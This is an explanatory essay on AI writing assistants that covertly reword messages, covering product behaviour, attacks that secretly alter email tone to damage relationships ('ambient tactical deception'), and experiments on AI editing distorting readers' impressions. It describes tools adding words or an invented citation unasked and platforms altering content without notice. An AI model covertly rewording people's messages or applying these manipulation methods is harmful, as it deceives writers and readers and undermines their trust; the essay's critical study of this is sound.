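# Covert rewording of messages by AI writing assistants: effects on mood and judgement, and what disclosure or consent would change

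## What covert rewording is, and the argument that it can influence people

Covert rewording is when software changes the wording of a person's message without the knowledge of the writer, the reader or both. Software has long edited people's messages, first through spelling checkers and autocorrect, as Stanford HAI's *When AI Writes Your Email* (2020) recounts, and then through Gmail's suggestions of whole sentences. Language models can now rewrite a finished email to sound warmer or firmer in a few seconds. Most users of these tools ask for the change and see the result. It is an open question whether covert rewording alters how the writer and reader feel and what they conclude about each other, and whether telling them about it would prevent these effects.

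Suppose Dana writes to a colleague:

> Sam, the March report is missing the figures for two regions. Please send them by noon on Thursday. I can't finish the summary without them. Dana

Software could soften this:

> Hi Sam, hope your week is going well! The March report is missing the figures for two regions. Could you please send them by noon on Thursday? I can't finish the summary without them. Thanks so much, Dana

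Or sharpen it:

> Sam. The March report is missing the figures for two regions. I need them by noon on Thursday. I can't finish the summary until you send them. Dana

Sam could do the same job from any of the three, because each gives the gap, the deadline and the reason. They differ in tone, which here means the attitude and emotion a message conveys, as opposed to the facts, requests and commitments it states.

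That boundary is easy to cross by accident. "Still missing" would add the implication that Dana had asked before, and "whenever you get a chance" would remove the deadline. If Sam then behaved differently, the change in content could explain it without any effect on mood. Even "could you" is a slight problem, since it turns an instruction into a question. Most office readers would take it as the same request, but perhaps not all. A fair test of the effects of tone therefore has to hold the content fixed.

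### Which changes count

The writer is the person whose message the software changes, and the reader is the person who receives it. Either may use the software. Cases differ in whether the software changes the message when the writer sends it or when the reader receives it, and in who knows about the change.

| Who knows | Software changes the outgoing message | Software changes the incoming message |
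| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | Dana accepts a softer draft and adds a line to say so | Sam turns on automatic translation and tells Dana |
| Writer only | Dana accepts a softer draft and sends it as her own | A company softens complaints before its support staff read them, and tells the customers but not the staff |
| Reader only | A company softens its staff's email, and tells the clients but not the staff | Sam sets up a filter that softens everything Dana sends |
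| Neither | A vendor or an intruder alters Dana's email as it leaves | A vendor or an intruder alters Dana's email as it arrives |

The definition is broad, since everything below the top row is covert. It includes Dana quietly accepting a suggestion, which many people do every day and few would call deceptive. It also includes ambient tactical deception, a proposed social-engineering attack in which software secretly alters genuine messages to change how people see each other. A person can know about a change without having agreed to it, so whose consent each case needs is a separate moral question.

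Covert rewording is part of a larger field, which *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) defines as mediated communication between people in which a computer agent "operates on behalf of a communicator by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. The definition excludes chatbots that represent nobody, as well as ranking algorithms and email filters, which affect whether a message is seen but don't change its words. The paper's dimensions for comparing tools include magnitude, which runs from a corrected spelling to a wholly generated message, and autonomy, which is how far the software acts without the sender's supervision. Sharpening Dana's email is a small change, but it would be worrying because the software acts without Dana's supervision.

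Under a strict reading of their definition, an intruder's software falls outside AI-mediated communication because it does not operate on behalf of Dana or Sam. The looser reading, which includes any computer agent that modifies, augments or generates messages between people, is more useful for this subject.

Autocorrect is a borderline case of covert rewording. It changes words unasked and the reader isn't told, so on a literal reading of the definition it is covert toward the reader. Changing "form" to "from" alters the wording, though correcting "teh" to "the" arguably doesn't. Such changes seldom matter for tone, but a reader can take typos as a sign that the writer was in a hurry. Hancock and colleagues cite earlier evidence that readers still held the sender responsible for spelling errors and did not blame the spellchecker. People may attribute a message's wording to its sender even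 when they know that software contributed to it.

When Dana accepts a tone suggestion, the rewording is covert only toward Sam. She has seen the words and adopted them, so if Sam concludes that she is in a friendly mood, she at least chose to give that impression. Hancock and colleagues noted in 2020 that senders already usually did not disclose the AI's part, and that recipients presumably took the messages to be the senders' own.

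Someone who turns on automatic translation knows that it replaces every word, but may not know that the translation is curter than the original. Under the definition, the change still counts as open to Sam, which is a weakness in the definition. If Dana doesn't know that Sam is reading a translation, the rewording is covert toward her.

A notification summary is not covert rewording, because the original message remains intact and one tap away. But if Sam answers Dana's email after reading only the summary, the summary has in effect replaced the email, and Dana does not know what he read.

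A human secretary who tidies Dana's letters also falls outside the definition, because the editor is a person. The comparison is still a useful check on intuition, since hardly anyone thinks a secretary wrongs the recipient by making a letter more polite. Part of the difference is that the secretary works for Dana, while writing software also serves the company that supplies it. In Stanford HAI's article, Hancock asked whether an agent that belongs to Google might have interests that conflict with the user's.

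### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that covert rewording influences people draws on two bodies of research. Work on social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access, supplies the idea of an unnoticed intermediary. Work on mood induction, a laboratory procedure meant to put people temporarily into a good or bad mood, supplies a link from words to feelings and from feelings to decisions. Put together, the argument has five premises:

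1. Software can change the tone of a message while keeping its facts, requests and commitments.
2. The people involved do not notice.
3. Altered tone changes the reader's mood.
4. Altered mood or tone changes judgement and behaviour.
5. Disclosure or consent would break the chain.

The claim that software can change tone is the least controversial. In *From Text to Self*, Fu, Foell and colleagues (2024) asked 14 people to run their own messages through AI tools for a week, with prompts such as "make it friendly" or "make it assertive", and collected 274 diary entries. The participants mostly liked the help, but complained that the tools padded their messages with tangents and too much emotion. They had asked for the changes and could read them before sending, so the study did not test whether people notice changes they did not ask for.

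The claim that rewording goes unnoticed has to hold separately for Dana, who wrote the message, and Sam, who received it. Dana can compare the sent version with what she wrote, if she looks at it. Sam has only the version he received and his memory of how Dana usually writes, so a change is probably much easier to hide from him.

Rewording could influence a reader by two routes, which the mood premise and the judgement premise don't separate. By the mood route, Sam might read the sharpened email, feel worse, and judge everything more harshly that morning, including Dana. By the inference route, he might conclude that Dana is annoyed with him without feeling anything in particular. If a curt email turned out to have little effect on most people's moods, the mood route would fail but the inference route would be unaffected. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026)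 isolates the inference route by keeping the sender fixed, leaving the polishing undisclosed, and measuring what a receiver infers about the sender's state from the polished text.

The rewording can affect Dana too, although the mood premise mentions only the reader. If Sam replies coldly to the sharpened email, Dana becomes a reader herself, and she will probably draw conclusions about Sam from his reply to words she never wrote.

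The premise about disclosure could be false even if covert rewording works as feared, because a person might know that software had made an email harsher and still take offence. Disclosure can also affect trust. In an experiment on Airbnb host profiles that Stanford HAI describes, readers trusted the profiles equally whether they were told that people had written them or that AI had helped. When they were told that the set was a mixture, they lost trust in the profiles that seemed formulaic or odd. A notice that a message "may" contain AI edits creates similar uncertainty, and it might make Sam suspicious of Dana without helping him understand what she meant.

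### How to read an effect size

Each link in the chain is a matter of degree, so it helps to have a common unit. Psychologists use the effect size *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average:

$$d = \frac{M_1 - M_2}{SD}$$

Suppose one group reads Dana's original email and another reads the sharpened one, and everyone then rates their mood from 1 to 7. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, an effect of *d* = 0.5 is a gap of 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 points, such as an average of 4.75 for the original and 4.0 for the sharpened version. With bell-shaped scores, about 69% of the people who read the original would be above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The groups would still overlap a great deal, and many people who read the sharpened email would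 be in a better mood than many who read the original.

On the mood route, an email's effect on judgement is its effect on mood multiplied by mood's effect on judgement. The result can be too small to see in any single email, even when both effects look sizeable in the laboratory. If the sharpened email lowers mood by *d* = 0.5, and a drop of one standard deviation in mood lowers a reader's rating of a colleague by 0.3 standard deviations (a figure invented for illustration), then the email lowers the rating by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 standard deviations. That is less than a quarter of a point on a rating scale with the same spread. This calculation assumes linear relationships and leaves out any effect through the inference route.

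Small effects may matter when the same software handles a very large number of messages, or they may cancel out. Hancock said in 2020 that the upbeat slant of Gmail's suggested replies might be no big deal, but that nobody knew.

### What writing assistants do as of late 2026

According to their makers, the widely used assistants for typed text suggest changes of tone and let the writer decide. Grammarly underlines a word or phrase, and the user clicks a card to accept the replacement. Its tone detector only displays an emoji. On a Mac, according to Apple's *Use Writing Tools to write, improve and summarise content on Mac*, the user selects text and then picks Friendly, Professional or Concise. Gmail's "Help me write" has similar buttons, with undo and redo, but when the user asks for a draft, the software chooses the tone. Google says these drafts match the user's own tone and style without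 explicit instructions, using details from the user's other emails and files.

Microsoft's *Get email coaching with Copilot in Outlook* describes how users can ask Copilot, Outlook's AI assistant, for comments on an email's tone, clarity and "reader sentiment". They can then apply the comments one by one or press a single button to regenerate the email with all of them. Copilot can now edit the email in place, but users still choose which suggestions to apply, according to Microsoft's *Copilot provides coaching feedback in chat* (2026). When Copilot writes the draft itself, Microsoft requires the user to choose to keep the draft before sending it. A writer can still apply every suggestion and send the email without reading the result, and so agree to changes without knowing what they were.

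Suggestions can also change a message's tone without replacing any of the user's words. Gmail's Smart Compose offers text by default as the user types (Google, *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*). Hancock and colleagues cite a finding that suggested replies in text messaging were overly positive ("sounds great!"), and they thought this might draw both correspondents toward more positive language. Some users find the offers intrusive. In *Get rid of Siri AI's aggressive writing controls in Mail*, Moren (2026) objected to AI controls that appeared uninvited over a short email reply, even though Mail had not changed the text. Moren found the off switch only in the Screen Time settings, which are mostly parental controls.

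Spelling correction is different because it acts without being asked. Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone* describes it as on by default, and Google (2019) launched Gmail's autocorrect the same way. Both companies briefly underline the corrected word so that the writer can undo the change. Apple's Live Translation automatically translates incoming texts in Messages once the user has turned it on.

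Dictation software goes further. The dictation app Wispr Flow has a feature that edits every dictation before the text appears, at a level the user picks once, according to Wispr's *How to Use Auto Cleanup (Beta)* (2026). The default level removes filler words and fixes grammar, a higher one edits for clarity and conciseness, and "None" pastes exactly what the person said, according to Wispr's *How do I use Smart Formatting & Backtrack*. The app also has separate style settings, including one called "Excited" that adds exclamation points. That changes tone on the definition above, though the user selects it. Wispr says the style settings do not rewrite tone because they change only capitals, punctuation and spacing. Google's dictation for the Mac also inserts "clean, polished text" at the cursor, according to Google's *Here’s how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026).

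Rambler, the AI dictation feature in Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, is the clearest counter-example to the rule that tone changes only on request. Android Authority describes it as trying to work out what the speaker wants to convey instead of transcribing each word. Users see the text only after they close the session, though 9to5Google (2026) notes that the older "Standard" dictation is still available in the settings. In *Gboard's Rambler Rewrites Your Intent*, Brunelle dictated "Provide citations." and got back "Please provide citations for this information." A second attempt produced an invented reference, "(Smith, 2023)". Brunelle had not asked for the added "please", which is the same kind of softening as in Dana's second email. This was one user's trial on private notes, so it doesn't show how often Rambler makes such changes, and a user who reads the text before sending it can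 catch them.

There is no public evidence that any mainstream assistant changes the tone of typed messages without telling the user. This conclusion rests mostly on help pages, which describe what a product is supposed to do and would be unlikely to mention secret rewording.

### A platform that altered content without notice

A large platform has changed what its users published without telling them, though the material was video rather than text. In 2025 YouTube began using machine learning to retouch Shorts, its short-form clips, after creators had uploaded them. By June, viewers had noticed oddities such as faces and hair that looked too clean to be real, according to Tubefilter (2025). More questions followed in August, when Rhett Shull, a musician with about 750,000 subscribers, posted a video about the retouching of clips on several channels, including his own. Some creators compared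 the look to plastic or an oil painting, according to SiliconANGLE's *YouTube tests AI edits on Shorts without disclosure, sparking creator backlash* (2025). YouTube replied that it was using traditional machine learning to unblur, denoise and clarify the footage, which did not address the complaint that creators had not been told. Koskie (2025), in *YouTube’s AI editing scandal reveals how reality can be manipulated*, observed that the creators had not consented and that neither they nor their viewers had known about the changes.

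That puts the episode in the bottom row of the table, where neither side knows. It shows that a major company was willing to alter material on its way from one person to another without telling either of them. It does not show that anyone has done the same to words, or that the retouching changed what viewers thought of the creators. People found out because the pictures looked wrong. Sam would be less likely to notice the change to Dana's email, because the sharpened version is ordinary English and Sam has nothing to compare it with.

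## Rewording real messages as a social-engineering attack

YouTube said it retouched clips to try to make them clearer. Several years earlier, in *Sorry*, Trowbridge, Westbrook and Sharevski (2018) of DePaul University had considered how someone with worse intentions could alter text. They proposed ambient tactical deception, which could target web pages as well as messages. "Ambient" refers to software that works unnoticed in the background, and "tactical deception" is an information-warfare term for deceiving an opponent.

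### How the attack differs from phishing

Most social engineering aims to get something out of the victim. In an example from Trowbridge and colleagues, a caller wants to know the name of an executive's dog and which bar the executive goes to. The caller asks the executive's assistant for the executive's home address, which is easy to find online, and casually asks about the dog and the bar as well. The assistant refuses to give the address but answers the other two questions because they don't seem to matter.

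Phishing, the best-known and most widespread form of social engineering according to *Digital Deception* (2023), does much the same by email. An attacker posing as the victim's bank sends a link to a fake login page, which records the password. The attacker has achieved their goal once the victim types it in.

In ambient tactical deception, an attacker rewords a message from a real sender. Suppose an intruder makes Dana's email to Sam about a gap in the March report sound harsher. Sam could check that the address is Dana's, find the gap in the report, and phone Dana to confirm that she emailed him about it, and none of this would reveal the rewording. Sharevski, Treebridge and Westbrook (2019) write in *Manipulation of Perceived Politeness in a Web-based Email Discourse* that the attacker's gain is what the victim "perceives" rather than what the victim "has". They suggested that an attacker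 could use this to slow down a competitor, poach unhappy employees or turn part of a group against its leader.

They also described the goal as "continuous compliance", an odd term, since the attacker never asks Sam to do anything. Sam draws his own conclusions about Dana and acts on them. These may not be the conclusions the attacker wants, and the experiments below suggest that this is a real difficulty.

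### The "lesser demon" and the "Sorry" prototype

The philosopher René Descartes imagined a demon powerful enough to deceive him about everything he perceived. Trowbridge and colleagues asked what a "lesser demon" could do by changing what a victim and other people hear each other say. It has to keep the changes small, because the illusion ends if the victim grows too suspicious. Such a demon couldn't make anyone do a particular thing, but the researchers thought that over time it could lead a victim to distrust a friend, or even change the victim's politics.

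That depends on small changes adding up. They might, because once Sam has decided that Dana is hostile, he will probably read her next email less charitably. But the effects might also fade if Sam has lunch with Dana every week and finds her friendly. Trowbridge and colleagues therefore thought the best targets would be people who rarely meet or speak outside electronic messages. None of the group's experiments tested whether the effects accumulate, because each participant took part in only one session.

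The prototype was a browser extension called "Sorry", which added that word to statements beginning with "I", so that "I don't agree" became "Sorry, I don't agree". Its makers had written it as a creative-coding project to soften social media. They reported that the altered statements mostly seemed apologetic or self-doubting, but sometimes sarcastic. "Sorry, I'm done with this", for example, could be read either way. They ended the paper by wondering whether such software might have benign uses.

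While developing the extension, they often forgot it was running and wondered why everyone on social media sounded so apologetic. They had previously had a similar experience with Jailbreak the Patriarchy, Danielle Sucher's extension that swaps gendered words. The words "her women" in a sentence about Napoleon's army made the swap obvious, but they could finish a news article without realising that the software had changed it.

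This is only an anecdote, but it is interesting because few people had better reason to suspect the software. They noticed the tone but attributed it to the people who had written the posts, which is the mistake an attacker would want. However, they were often reading posts by strangers, whose usual style they presumably didn't know, whereas Sam knows how Dana writes.

### Why a reader might not suspect anything

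The claim that readers won't suspect tampering rests on truth-default theory, which the communication researcher Timothy Levine developed to explain how well people detect lies. According to Levine, people believe others, without even considering that they might be lying, unless something triggers suspicion. If a trigger is strong enough, or several weaker ones add up, they scrutinise the message and look for evidence. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that people need this default because checking every piece of incoming information would be too great a burden.

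Trowbridge and colleagues extended truth-default theory from people to tools. They suggested that readers presume the words on the screen are the words the author wrote. That seems true of most people, but the theory concerns whether another person is being honest, and Dana is being honest. Sam could become suspicious of her and decide that she was hiding a grudge without ever doubting his email program, so a trigger may not protect him. He could also uncover the tampering without suspecting anyone, just by asking Dana what he had done to annoy her.

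According to a rival theory, the adaptive lie detector account, people weigh whatever evidence they have in a roughly Bayesian way, and rely on what usually happens in that kind of situation when the evidence is thin. Levine and Street note in *Lie–truth judgments* that the two theories propose very different processes but make many of the same predictions about behaviour. They probably make the same prediction about Sam, because he has read thousands of emails and, as far as he knows, nobody had tampered with any of them. The argument that the reader will be unsuspecting therefore doesn't depend much on which theory is correct.

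Neither theory specifies how large a change in tone must be to make a reader suspicious. People can also discover the rewording by accident. Sharevski and colleagues pointed out that people who read the same email on a phone and a computer may see two different versions, and that earlier messages quoted in a thread can expose a change. For example, Dana might notice words she never wrote in the message quoted below Sam's reply.

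### The politeness experiment

To find out whether rewording could alter how people see each other, Sharevski and colleagues turned to politeness theory, which the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed. Brown and Levinson start from two things people want from others: approval, and freedom to do as they choose. They call these positive and negative face. A request threatens the second, because complying with it takes up the other person's time. Speakers therefore soften requests, and soften them more when the request weighs more. Brown and Levinson express the weight as a sum:

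$$W = D + P + R$$

Here *D* is the social distance between the two people, *P* is the receiver's power over the person asking, and *R* is how much the request imposes on the receiver. The least polite request is blunt, such as "We need a budget, now!" Requests that appeal to friendliness are more polite, and requests that apologise for the intrusion are more polite still. The most polite are hints, such as a remark that proposals with budgets are more likely to get funding.

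The theory explains how writers choose their words. Sharevski and colleagues wanted to know whether readers would infer the relationship from those words. They recruited 36 people (26 men and 10 women) from a university's research pool, all native English speakers with at least a year's experience of workplace email, and told them that the study was about the effectiveness of email at work. Each participant came to the lab alone and was asked to imagine being a remote worker with a colleague called Sidney, whom they had never met, and to assume that they could do what Sidney asked.

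Each participant read a blunt request for a budget and answered three questions aloud, about the degree of imposition, the power distance and the social distance between sender and receiver. They then answered the same questions about a polite version, which began "I know you are busy", asked for a meeting of just half an hour, and mentioned that the proposal was due that day.

| Judgement of the polite email, compared with the blunt one | More | Less | No change |
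| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imposition on the receiver | 32 | 0 | 4 |
| Receiver's power over the sender | 29 | 0 | 7 |
| Social distance | 25 | 8 | 3 |

Of the 29 who thought the receiver had gained power, 22 thought the receiver now had the upper hand and seven thought the two were equal. Sharevski and colleagues concluded that an attacker could covertly manipulate the perceptions of most receivers.

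The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the rewording wasn't covert. Every participant read both versions, one after the other, and answered the same three questions each time, whereas in real life Sam would see only one version. Seeing both made the difference in wording obvious, so participants may have guessed what the experimenter expected and adjusted their answers, which psychologists call a demand effect.

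Everyone also read the blunt email first and the polite one second. No control group read the same email twice, so there is no way to know how many people would have changed their answers anyway. Four participants saw no change in imposition, even though they had just read two visibly different emails. The researchers took this as a sign that the manipulation had gone unnoticed, but one explanation these participants gave was that the budget was due by the end of the day however the email sounded, which is a sensible reason to give the same answer twice.

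The two emails also differed in content as well as tone. One participant said the second sounded "more like a meeting request". If the blunt email asked only for a budget, as seems likely, the polite one asked for more of the receiver's time, so "more imposition" might describe its content correctly.

Some participants may also have misunderstood "degree of imposition", a technical phrase from politeness theory, to mean something like consideration. The researchers counted 32 of the 36 people as seeing more imposition in the polite email, but the participants' explanations mostly sound like descriptions of a less demanding email. They called it "more polite and courteous" and said that it was "acknowledging the effort of the receiver", and one said that the sender was "mincing words". Without the full transcripts, it is hard to say what the count of 32 measures.

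Sharevski and colleagues also did not measure mood or what participants would have done about the request. They wrote that the design, the content of the emails and the choice of politeness strategies might all have influenced the answers, and that the results were initial support for the idea, not an authoritative test.

### Politeness can read as coldness

The social distance result is probably the most useful one because participants disagreed about the direction of the change, which is not the reason the researchers gave. They reported that perceived distance changed for 92% of participants. Of these, 25 thought the polite email showed a more distant relationship and eight thought it showed a closer one.

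Most participants thought the blunt email reflected a friendlier relationship than the polite one. They described the people in the blunt email as "pretty casual" and apparently close, and those in the polite email as "more formal" and "not super cool with each other". Close colleagues can skip the careful courtesy that people use with strangers and superiors.

Brown and Levinson's sum shows why readers might disagree. A reader can tell from a very polite request, at most, that the total is high. They can't tell whether the sender feels distant, thinks the receiver is important or knows that the request is a nuisance. To decide which, they will presumably use whatever else they know about the sender. Participants in this study knew nothing about Sidney, so they had to guess. Sam knows Dana, and if she has sent him brisk notes for years, a sudden "I know you are busy, but" may make him wonder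 what has gone wrong between them. A new colleague might find the same words considerate.

Some evidence also supports the more intuitive view that softer wording builds trust. Trowbridge and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lam of emails in student teams, in which softened instructions supported trust and a threat to deduct points was less effective at building it. The 2019 paper describes both effects. In one passage, a colleague's emails grow more polite and the victim wonders whether the colleague has become distant. In another, an attacker sets two correspondents against each other by making their messages terse and rude. Because either could happen, an attacker who wants to damage a relationship would need to know a good deal about it before choosing whether to make the messages politer or ruder, and a company that softens everybody's email might make some of its users seem cold.

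### Experiments on posts, tweets and spoken news

The same group then ran three larger experiments on the attack, which they renamed malware-induced misperception (malware is software designed to do harm). These experiments no longer used email, and in two of them the software changed the content of the text as well as its wording.

Sharevski, Treebridge and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Trolling*, randomly assigned 311 people aged 18 to 34 to see one of two versions of a Facebook post about political bullying on a college campus. The comments under the original post leaned conservative. In the altered version, the software had swapped "liberal" with "conservative", "far-left" with "far-right" and "Trump" with "Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez", which made the comments lean liberal. The study tested the spiral of silence, a theory that people keep quiet when they believe most others disagree with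 them. The sample leaned liberal, so the altered comments should have made participants more willing to speak.

People who saw the altered comments said they were slightly more likely to comment themselves. Their average stated likelihood was 2.42, compared with 2.08 for people who saw the originals, a gap of about *d* = 0.2 (p = .031, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time). The paper also reports that people who saw the altered version were more likely to tell someone about the post offline (p = .038), but the printed averages show the opposite, with 3.88 for the altered version and 3.95 for the original. The study compared four possible responses, and neither result remains statistically significant after a standard correction for four comparisons. It also measured only what people said they would do.

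Even if the effect is real, it tells us little about tone. Sharevski and colleagues say that the malware preserves the factual structure of a post, but switching the blame in a comment between liberals and conservatives changes what the comment claims, just as changing "Thursday" to "Tuesday" would change what Dana's email claims.

The edits in *To Tweet or Not to Tweet* (Sharevski, Jachim and Florek, 2020) went further. The software turned a tweet supporting vaccines into one opposing them by replacing "Many" with "No", reversed its hashtags, and quadrupled its counts of replies, retweets and likes. Of the 315 participants, the 260 who supported vaccines all saw the altered tweet. Seventy-five of them wrote their own reply, 182 chose one of three ready-made replies and three did not respond.

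Sharevski and colleagues concluded that the malware could silence people because only 28.8% of vaccine supporters wrote their own reply. But nearly 99% of the supporters chose to answer the tweet in some way, and picking "All experts deny any vaccines-autism link" from a menu does not clearly count as silence. The study also has no baseline for supporters, since none of them saw the unaltered tweet. The 32 vaccine opponents did see it, and five wrote their own replies, but the two groups differed in their opinions as well as in what they read.

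The voice assistant study comes closest to a test of tone. Sharevski, Babin and colleagues (2020), in *Meet Malexa, Alexa's Malicious Twin*, randomly split 220 people into two groups of 110 and had Amazon's Alexa read them three headlines about workplace safety cases. One group heard that a rail company "faces major retribution of $130,000", and that the government "fines" a second company and "punishes" a third. The other heard that the rail company "gets off easy with retribution of $130,000", and that the government "gives a slap on the wrist" to the second company and "penalizes" the third. The companies, the injuries and the $130,000 were the same in both versions.

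The effect was large. More than 80% of the women who heard the first version thought the government's response was adequate, compared with about 26% of the women who heard the second. Among men the figures were about 77% and 34%. From the printed averages and standard deviations, the difference between the two whole groups works out at about *d* = 1.2. On whether the response had benefited the workers, and whether it had benefited the companies, the differences were about 0.7. (The paper gives its rating scale as running from 1 for "extremely adequate" to 7 for "extremely inadequate", which would reverse the result. The percentages agree with the text, so the researchers probably printed the scale backwards.)

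A *d* of 1.2 is far bigger than any effect in the Facebook study, but the question was unusually easy to influence. "Gets off easy" is already an opinion about whether the penalty was adequate. Participants heard that opinion from what they took to be a news source, and then the researchers asked them for their own. This is a bit like adding "I'm annoyed with you" to Dana's email and then asking Sam whether Dana is annoyed. The rewording also removed information, since someone who hears "a slap on the wrist" no longer learns that the second company received a fine. Only the change from "punishes" to "penalizes" looks like purely a change of tone, and its separate effect is unknown because participants rated the three headlines together.

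The study also had no neutral version, so the difference between the groups could come from the harsh wording in one, the lenient wording in the other, or both. "Major retribution" is strong language for a fine. For the inference route, the study does show that a covert change of wording can change listeners' judgements when they have no other information. But these listeners had heard three unfamiliar headlines once and answered straight away, so it doesn't follow that Sam would revise his opinion of someone he has worked with for years.

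### Whether anyone has carried out such an attack

In 2020, Sharevski and colleagues wrote that the attack had "yet to emerge in the wild", and there still seems to be no public record of anyone using it to change the tone of other people's messages. However, criminals and spies have gained the ability to do so.

*Incident Response Casefile* (Ben David, 2019) describes a real case in which an Israeli startup was waiting for a million-dollar investment from a Chinese venture capital firm. The firm believed it had sent the money, but the startup never received it. An attacker had got between them using addresses that closely resembled theirs. According to Vice, each side's emails went to the attacker, who added false information and bank details before forwarding them. Neither organisation realised that someone was altering its emails, at least until the money went missing. However, the attacker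 was changing facts in order to get the money.

Espionage software can also alter genuine email. In *Turla LightNeuron*, Faou (2019) analysed a program that ran on victims' mail servers and could read, modify or block any message passing through them. Faou attributed it to Turla, a long-established espionage group, which had used it against diplomatic organisations in Eastern Europe and the Middle East. The commands Faou recovered showed that its operators mostly used it to steal files.

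Browser extensions, the route the DePaul researchers had in mind, show the same pattern. Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher (2025), in *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, examined 5,551 AI-themed extensions that appeared in Google's Chrome Web Store over nine months. The harms they describe are stolen data and redirected web traffic. Unit 42, a security research team, sorted such malicious extensions into six categories, which include spyware and search hijackers but not covert rewording. In the campaign reported in TechRadar's *Fake Chrome AI extensions targeted over 300,000 users to steal emails*, 15 of the fake AI assistants could read Gmail messages and unsent drafts, and sent what they read to the attackers.

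Such attacks could have happened without being reported, because a victim who never notices an attack can't report it, and security researchers mostly look for stolen data, which leaves traces that a missing "thanks" does not. Still, attackers with access to someone's email can usually take money or secrets, and making Sam dislike Dana is worth much less to most of them. Sharevski and colleagues acknowledged that the effort of targeting one person at a time might put attackers off, when false content could reach a mass audience. Part of that effort was technical, because the early prototypes relied on fixed lists of words to find and replace. A language model can now rewrite the whole email with little effort from the attacker, but working out how Sam would react to a politer email from Dana is still difficult.

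## How AI editing changes the tone that readers perceive

AI editing can change how a writer comes across even when nobody intends it to. The best evidence comes from five experiments on political writing, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). Thousands of British readers rated paragraphs that people had written with and without AI. Most other studies have used software to score the text, and their findings on emotion partly conflict.

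### How to measure a distortion

In the main experiment, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political propositions, for example that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave one of these three inputs to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, which wrote a new paragraph from it. Participants could edit the AI paragraphs until they reflected their opinion, but changed only 23% of them.

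Another 10,017 people then rated the paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the writer's apparent stance, emotions, personality and income. Each reader saw ten paragraphs, and nobody told them that AI might be involved. Readers would very rarely have seen both versions of the same paragraph, so a demand effect is much less likely than in the politeness experiment, where everyone read both emails.

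Röttger and colleagues define a distortion as the systematic difference between how readers see the same writers with and without AI. If readers give Dana's own paragraph an average of 45 for optimism and the AI version 55, the distortion for that pair is +10. The researchers estimated the average distortion across all pairs with a statistical model that allowed for some readers giving higher ratings than others. They left out the 16% of cases in which writers preferred their own paragraph, because those writers would probably not have used the AI version.

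| What readers judged | Average shift with AI (points out of 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Informativeness | +23.4 |
| Optimism | +9.6 |
| Clarity | +9.5 |
| Hope | +9.1 |
| Confidence | +7.8 |
| Friendliness | +4.5 |
| Extremity of political opinion | +4.5 |
| Excitement | +4.2 |
| Anger | −3.7 |
| Disgust | −3.5 |
| Fear | −0.7 |

All 29 attributes shifted by more than chance would explain. Readers also thought that the AI-assisted writers were better educated, richer, and much more likely to be native English speakers. All three AI models shifted nearly every attribute in the same direction.

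Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of what writers think and feel with the writers' own answers to the same questions, and found that AI made the impressions less accurate. This supports calling the change a distortion, rather than a truer picture of people who write clumsily.

### Editing a finished text changes it less

The effects in the table are larger than those of AI editing a finished message, because the table averages over all three kinds of input. In a third of cases the AI had only a number, and in another third it had only bullet points, so it had to invent most of the wording and some of the reasoning.

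Readers rated 20 attributes from 0 to 100. The average shift in either direction was 10.5 points when the AI had only the number and 10.2 when it had the bullet points. When it had the writer's full paragraph, the average shift was 6.0 points with the instruction to "improve" it and 4.8 with the instruction to "rewrite" it. "Improve" may have produced the larger shift because it invites the model to fix perceived weaknesses.

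The standard deviation of perceived confidence was 24.1 points for human paragraphs and 20.5 for AI-assisted ones, so the 7.8-point shift is about *d* = 0.35 in the units used earlier. If the shift in confidence shrinks in proportion to the overall average when the AI has the full paragraph, it would be about 4 or 5 points, or *d* = 0.2. This estimate is rough, but it is probably closer than the 7.8-point figure to what would happen to Dana's email.

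The fall in spread from 24.1 to 20.5 also means that AI made writers harder to tell apart. Writers at the 10th percentile for perceived confidence without AI gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained only 2.6. Part of that contrast may be luck, since a paragraph that happened to get harsh readers would tend to score better with new ones, but such luck would not narrow the overall spread. If software edits everyone's email, Sam may find it harder to tell when Dana is sure of something and when she is guessing.

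### Effects on trust and persuasion

In June 2026 the researchers tested whether these impressions affect what readers do, using 8,798 new participants. In one experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. Each reader got 20p and decided how much to give to the writer of a paragraph. Readers were told the writer would receive triple that amount and could return some of it, so giving more showed more trust. On average, readers gave 1.56p more to writers of AI-assisted paragraphs.

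The other 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political propositions on a 100-point scale before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.41 points further toward the paragraph's position than human-written ones did.

The effects on trust and persuasion were both larger where AI had changed readers' impressions more. The researchers chose 200 pairs of paragraphs with high distortion and 200 with low distortion. In the high-distortion group, AI raised trust by 2.49p and persuasion by 2.87 points. In the low-distortion group, it raised trust by only 0.58p and had no detectable effect on persuasion.

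Röttger and colleagues infer that the effects come specifically from AI that distorts. They may be right, but their experiment can't establish this because they did not randomly assign paragraphs to be distorted a lot or a little. They had already found that AI changes weak writing more than strong writing, so the high-distortion pairs probably contained more bad human paragraphs, which would be easy to beat for reasons that have little to do with tone.

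All the paragraphs in these two experiments also came from the bullet-point condition, where the AI wrote from notes and could add its own arguments. Better arguments should make a paragraph more persuasive. The results show that AI help can make people trust a stranger somewhat more, but not that a friendlier wording of the same facts would.

### Whether AI flattens emotion or adds it

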